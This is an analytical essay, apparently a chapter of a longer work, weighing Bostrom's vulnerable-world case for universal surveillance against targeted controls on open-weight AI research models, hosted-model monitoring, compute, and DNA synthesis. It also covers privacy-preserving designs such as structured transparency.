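Bostrom writes that if the system's cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not estimate the tags' actual cost. His claim is true if world GDP per person is above $14,000, and whether it is depends on the measure used.

When Bostrom published the paper in 2019, the world had about 7.8 billion people, so the total cost would have been $1.09 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), slightly more than he claimed. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was around $135 trillion and the cost about 0.8 per cent of it. By 2025, growth and inflation had reduced the share at market rates to about 1 per cent. Market rates are probably better for estimating the cost of imported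 cameras and chips, and purchasing power parity for estimating the wages of local officers.

The cost would also be a larger share of GDP in poor countries than the world average. In a country that produces $1,000 a head, $140 is 14 per cent of GDP, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system.

Staff could be a large part of the cost. If the software raised one false alarm per person per week, and an officer needed five minutes to handle each one, the system would need about 17 million full-time officers. At $20,000 per officer, staffing would take about 30 per cent of the budget.

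Bostrom suggests that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime. But it would save that money only if governments used the tags against ordinary crime. If officials could use the system only to prevent mass destruction, it would threaten people's liberty less but save almost no money.

### Why it would have to come first

Bostrom argues against waiting to build a surveillance system like this until governments know that a black ball exists, because the system would take many years to build and the warning could be as short as hours or days. Open research models could leave even less time. Suppose a recipe for mass destruction would otherwise surface in 20 years, and the system takes ten years to build. Governments could safely wait ten years before starting. If open models brought the discovery forward to year five, the system would be five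 years late even if construction began today.

Political support for surveillance might also arrive too late. Bostrom expects voters would demand protection if the first attacks destroyed a few cities. They would have no such warning if a pathogen killed billions at its first release. Officials would face Szilard's difficulty of explaining the danger without revealing how to create it.

Agreements between countries take longer still. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. Bostrom acknowledges one encouraging precedent, the Montreal Protocol, through which governments dealt with damage to the ozone layer.

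Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it fully on.

### One lax state is enough

Preventive policing in most countries would not be enough against a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, because someone could prepare it in whichever country watched its citizens least. Bostrom compares a country that refuses this surveillance to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country is otherwise well governed and refuses because its constitution protects privacy.

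If 190 states each had a 99 per cent chance of running a reliable policing system, independently of the others, the chance that all of them did would be only 15 per cent. This is why Bostrom pairs preventive policing with global governance. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would do instead of a world government, though most countries would presumably find that hard to accept.

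A rule against publishing weights has a similar weakness, since one country that allows publication can supply everyone else. But the rule needs the agreement of far fewer governments, because only a handful of countries have developers near the frontier. A pathogen that an amateur could make would require surveillance in all 190 countries.

### Four points of control

Governments and companies could intervene at several points between a model's training and an attack.

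| Point of control | What someone there can observe | Who bears the burden | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | Which models developers train and plan to publish | Developers and everyone who wanted the weights | Stolen weights, foreign releases and existing copies |
| Use of hosted models | Customers' identities, questions and answers | Every customer, including honest scientists | Anyone running a private copy |
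| Large computing facilities | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Data centre owners and large customers | Models small enough for a home computer |
| Physical inputs such as synthetic DNA | Orders, buyers and deliveries | Suppliers and laboratories | Weapons made from ordinary materials |

Control at release intrudes least on private life, because inspectors visit companies and don't need to know what anyone asks a model. Some control is also possible just after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope as the places where oversight of open models happens, because researchers and auditors can inspect the models there. It adds that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. A site that removed a dangerous model would also have to recognise altered copies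 of it.

Checks on who rents data centre hardware would not affect people with ordinary computers, but they might not work for long. If the hardware needed for a given level of research ability halved every year, then in six years a single accelerator could run a model as capable as Kimi K3, which needs 64 today. Rental records also show little about what a customer is doing. To tell whether a customer is searching for a weapon or a drug, a data centre owner would have to inspect the work itself, which would be much more intrusive.

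Controls on physical inputs also work against people who never used AI. Bostrom recommends tracking important biological materials and equipment, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers, and vetting staff in certain laboratories. The United States has required institutions that handle dangerous pathogens to assess their staff, and such vetting became more important after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In 2019 Bostrom wrote that these kinds of rules were not coordinated globally, so a malicious person could look for a country with weaker ones, and that they concentrated on samples of microorganisms when information and technology were becoming the greater worry. Regulators would also have to know which inputs matter, and a newly discovered weapon might use something nobody had thought to track.

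### Hosted models and the privacy of research

A company that hosts a research model can see the research people do with it. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage of hosted models over open ones, because the company can track misuse and study new threats. But a biologist who asks a hosted model about an unpublished idea sends it to the company's computers, and the company's staff may see it.

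Some of this surveillance takes place before anyone uses the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a model for biology and drug discovery that only eligible organizations can use, through a trusted-access programme. For trusted access in biology, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Its life sciences application includes a check of government identity documents. A scientist with no institution would presumably find it hard to qualify.

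Providers may also keep customers' prompts and the models' answers. Anthropic at first stored both for at least 30 days for its most capable models, or longer during a safety investigation, and did not let business customers opt out. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that some business customers objected. Anthropic now offers eligible customers a temporary exemption from retention while it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring with the option of keeping the records in cloud storage that the customer controls.

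An attacker can divide a project into hundreds of requests that each look harmless, and a company can connect them only if it keeps records. Even a 30-day record might miss a project spread over six months or several accounts. Better detection would require companies to keep records longer and share more with each other, which would reduce everyone else's privacy.

This is still far less surveillance than the Panopticon. The provider learns what customers ask but not what they do at home, and anyone can decline to use the model. However, if all good research models were hosted, a scientist who declined would have to work without the best tools. The providers would also hold detailed records of the world's unfinished research, which rivals would want to steal and governments might demand. Running an open-weight model on a private machine avoids these problems, but it gives attackers the same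 privacy as scientists.

### Copies already downloaded

A government that banned a model after its release would have to find the copies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each and fit on a portable hard drive. An owner could encrypt the file so an inspector could not tell what it was, or keep the drive in a drawer.

If a model had ten million holders and 99 per cent of them obeyed an order to delete it, 100,000 copies would remain. Those who kept theirs would include most of the people the ban was meant to stop. To find them, the authorities would have to search private machines routinely or require every computer to report what it runs. Bostrom notes that the Panopticon would not need to break encryption, because its wearable tags would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Even that might fail with a model that automates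 research, which could run unattended for weeks with nothing on the screen.

*The Open Weight Paradox* warns that closing access without other measures moves the security problem to less visible places that are harder to govern. It proposes several layers of control, including hardware verification and legal liability for companies that distribute open models commercially. Liability would make hosting companies more careful without requiring home searches, but it would do little about anonymous uploaders.

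### Whether universal surveillance is the best answer

A critic's reconstruction of the case for universal surveillance helps to show where it is weakest. It has four premises:

1. Enough people can get the information needed to cause a global catastrophe.
2. Enough people can get the physical means.
3. At least one person wants to cause a catastrophe.
4. Real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere, is the best way to reduce the risk.

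The conclusion is that governments should consider such surveillance. Bostrom does not commit himself to the premises, and the reconstruction leaves out global governance, which he considers as necessary as surveillance. The reconstruction also concerns deliberate attacks, so it applies mainly to Type-1 vulnerabilities.

An attack requires one person or group to have the motive, the information and the means, which is rare today. An open research model would make the information easier to get, but the means could remain scarce. Premise 4 is the most doubtful, because the first three premises could all be true of a pathogen that governments could stop more cheaply by screening DNA orders and improving ventilation.

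The critic doubts the fourth premise even if good people run the system, voters approve of it, every country takes part and it works. People who know they are being watched may avoid strange ideas or, as Bostrom similarly suggests, become "more guarded and blandly conventional". A scientist might drop an odd but harmless experiment because an officer could mistake it for a weapon. The British have largely adapted to cameras in public places, but that is a poor guide to how people would adapt to wearing a camera around the neck, because street cameras leave them free at home.

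A successful system could also make people careless. If governments believed the tags would stop every attack, they might spend less on vaccines and emergency food, which would make the first failure much worse.

### The danger of a standby system

A surveillance system on standby would tempt whoever controlled it. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined every home being required to have cameras that the police could turn on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could use them against its citizens.

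Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Suppose a careful system carries a 10 per cent chance of tyranny, and a hurried one built during a crisis carries a 50 per cent chance. If building the careful system removes the need for the hurried one, it lowers the risk of tyranny only if the chance of such a crisis is above 20 per cent. Below that, it raises the risk of tyranny and can be justified only by the catastrophes it prevents. Bostrom accepts that the added risk might be worth taking.

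Repression could also create more of the people the system is meant to catch, as Ćirković fears. This would matter most for a weapon that needs only one user. If there were 8,000 attackers and each had a one in 10,000 chance of evading the police, the chance that at least one got through would be 55 per cent. Doubling the number of attackers would raise it to 80 per cent. Ćirković recommends persuading radicals to give up their views, which might reduce the number of would-be attackers without any new surveillance.

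Some attackers might also try to get jobs in the surveillance service, where they could learn what it looks for. The Panopticon's overseers watch the officers for this reason, but someone then has to watch the overseers.

### Fast and quiet attacks

How well surveillance works depends on how long an attacker needs and how unusual the preparations look. Suppose the police have a 2 per cent chance each day of noticing an attacker's preparations. The chance of being caught is then 99.9 per cent for a group that needs a year, 45 per cent for one that needs a month, and 2 per cent for a person who needs one afternoon. Ordinary policing might therefore cope fairly well with Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes", which take five people a year, but hardly at all with a bomb that one person can make in an afternoon.

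The necessary success rate also depends on how destructive the weapon is. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would be lost. That would be horrific, though civilization might survive it. If any one of the 8,000 could destroy civilization alone, the police would have to stop about 99.999 per cent of them to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all.

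The software would also need criteria for identifying weapons work. In "easy nukes", it would have to distinguish a bomb from a school project with a battery and some glass, so its designers would need the recipe for the bomb. Bostrom's system is therefore best suited to a technology that the authorities already understand. A holder who discovered a new weapon and told nobody could prepare it in full view of the cameras, and the software might classify the work as a hobby.

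### Structured transparency

Some researchers think better design could avoid much of the conflict between privacy and security. Garfinkel (2018) argued in a talk that it may be possible to increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks. An airport scanner, for example, lets staff search only the bags that look suspicious instead of having to open everyone's.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) generalizes the idea as structured transparency, which lets people use information for an agreed purpose and nothing else. It has five components. Input privacy lets someone process data without seeing it, and output privacy stops them from inferring the data from the result. Input verification shows that the data is genuine, and output verification shows that the computer did the agreed calculation. Flow governance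 determines who can change the rules. For example, cryptographers have designed a way for police to find out which phones were near several crime scenes. The police compare encrypted lists of phone numbers and learn only the numbers that appear on all of them.

In *Security without Dystopia*, the engineer Eric Drexler sketches how surveillance against terrorism could limit what investigators learn. AI systems inside a secure boundary could examine a lot of raw data but report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could then ask a limited number of questions about a particular case. Strong evidence would give them access to more information, much as a court order does now, and the most sensitive steps would need permission from several independent organizations.

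A limit on how many files investigators can open works much better against mass persecution than against selective persecution. If investigators in a country of 50 million could open 10,000 files a year, a government would need a century to spy on a million opponents, but less than three weeks to spy on 500 journalists and opposition politicians.

Shared permission also involves a compromise, between preventing abuse and being able to act in an emergency. Suppose five organizations hold keys, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If any three can open the system, the chance that corrupt keyholders can open it without an honest one is 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single keyholder. Requiring all five keys lowers it to 0.001 per cent. But if each honest keyholder also had a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the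 system would fail to open 41 per cent of the time. These figures would not hold in a country where one party appointed all five keyholders, because the chances would no longer be independent.

Parts of such a system already exist. Drexler mentions banks that look for fraud in anonymized transactions and census offices that limit what researchers can ask. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile sites and satellite observation of silos, so that each could check the other's compliance without learning everything. Inspectors could similarly verify a treaty on AI releases by confirming what a developer had trained without taking a copy of the model.

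Tests with AI companies have been promising but small. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two that used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. In one, outside researchers studied whether the video site Dailymotion disproportionately favoured sexually suggestive videos, and found that it did not. They did this without seeing the site's data. In the other, Britain's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested a model on biology questions. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it ran, to hide the questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the institute. The test took less than two hours, but it used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of questions.

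Both pilots examined AI systems whose owners could refuse any question, whereas police surveillance cannot depend on the suspect's consent. The closest thing to structured transparency for research in 2026 is probably the monitoring that AI companies are building for business customers. Besides Anthropic's new safeguards, OpenAI has previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect misuse spread over many requests without OpenAI reading the prompts. In both cases, the company's software still has to process the customer's text. This monitoring also works only on hosted models, because a person running an open model at home can leave the monitor out.

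### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could protect people from catastrophe and leave them at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". It would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while preserving privacy, personal liberty and most scientific research. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

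He proposes it as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would help only if everyone building advanced AI had good intentions. He argues that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, and more naturally preventive. His argument fits open weights well, because a developer's safety proof would no longer apply once someone had retrained the model, but a monitoring system might still detect what that person did next.

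Nielsen finds some encouragement in existing surveillance. He thinks companies like Apple have done surprisingly little harm to individuals, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen. He adds that most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or effective competition, and have rarely shared the work among organizations with different motives. Designers could therefore try many improvements that past regimes never wanted. The messaging service Signal shows what is possible when the people in charge put users first.

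These reasons are suggestive, but they partly conflict, because competition will be hard to maintain if surveillance is naturally a monopoly. Apple also has no police force, and its customers can buy another phone, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a government with the same information would behave.

Nielsen left the design of provably beneficial surveillance for later work, and nobody appears to have built such a system as of the end of 2026. It is still a research goal, so a government deciding today whether to allow a release could not rely on it. Nielsen calls Bostrom's Panopticon an extreme solution and suspects that there are other solutions.

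### Black balls that targeted controls could handle

The dilemma is real for some possible technologies and avoidable for others. It depends on what an attacker would need after the discovery.

| What an attack would require | What could prevent it or limit the harm | Whom the authorities would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce material such as plutonium | Guarding the material | Nuclear facilities and suppliers |
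| Synthetic DNA | Screening orders and customers | DNA suppliers and owners of synthesis machines |
| Continuing help from a very large model | Checks at data centres | Large customers |
| Infection through the air | Masks, clean air and vaccines | Almost nobody |
| Ordinary materials and an afternoon | Interception of each attempt | Everyone |

In the first four cases, openly released research models need not lead to anything like the Panopticon. With the money the Panopticon would cost, governments could give everyone a $40 respirator each year and have $100 per person left for vaccines and ventilation.

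Several imperfect controls can also stop more attackers together than any one of them would alone. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of getting past the checks at a data centre, a 20 per cent chance of getting past DNA screening and a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the police, they would have a 3 per cent chance of getting past all three. This assumes that the controls fail independently, but someone with a small model and a private synthesis machine could avoid both the data centre checks and the DNA screening. Against a pathogen that needs only one release, a 3 per cent chance per attacker is still far too high, so governments would need the defences as well.

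The last row of the table justifies Bostrom's worry. If anybody could destroy a city with household materials in an afternoon, and no defence were possible, there would be no particular materials or people to single out for control. Governments would have to choose between near-universal surveillance and repeated disasters, and the surveillance might fail anyway. Withholding research models before anyone discovers such a method is the only measure considered here that could postpone that choice without watching the public.

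Broad surveillance would become harder to postpone over time. If 20 organizations can train a sufficiently capable model today and the number doubles every year, about 20,000 will be able to in ten years. Inspecting 20 organizations is comparable to inspecting nuclear plants, but inspecting 20,000, many of them small and some of them secret, would require much of the surveillance that early restriction was supposed to avoid.
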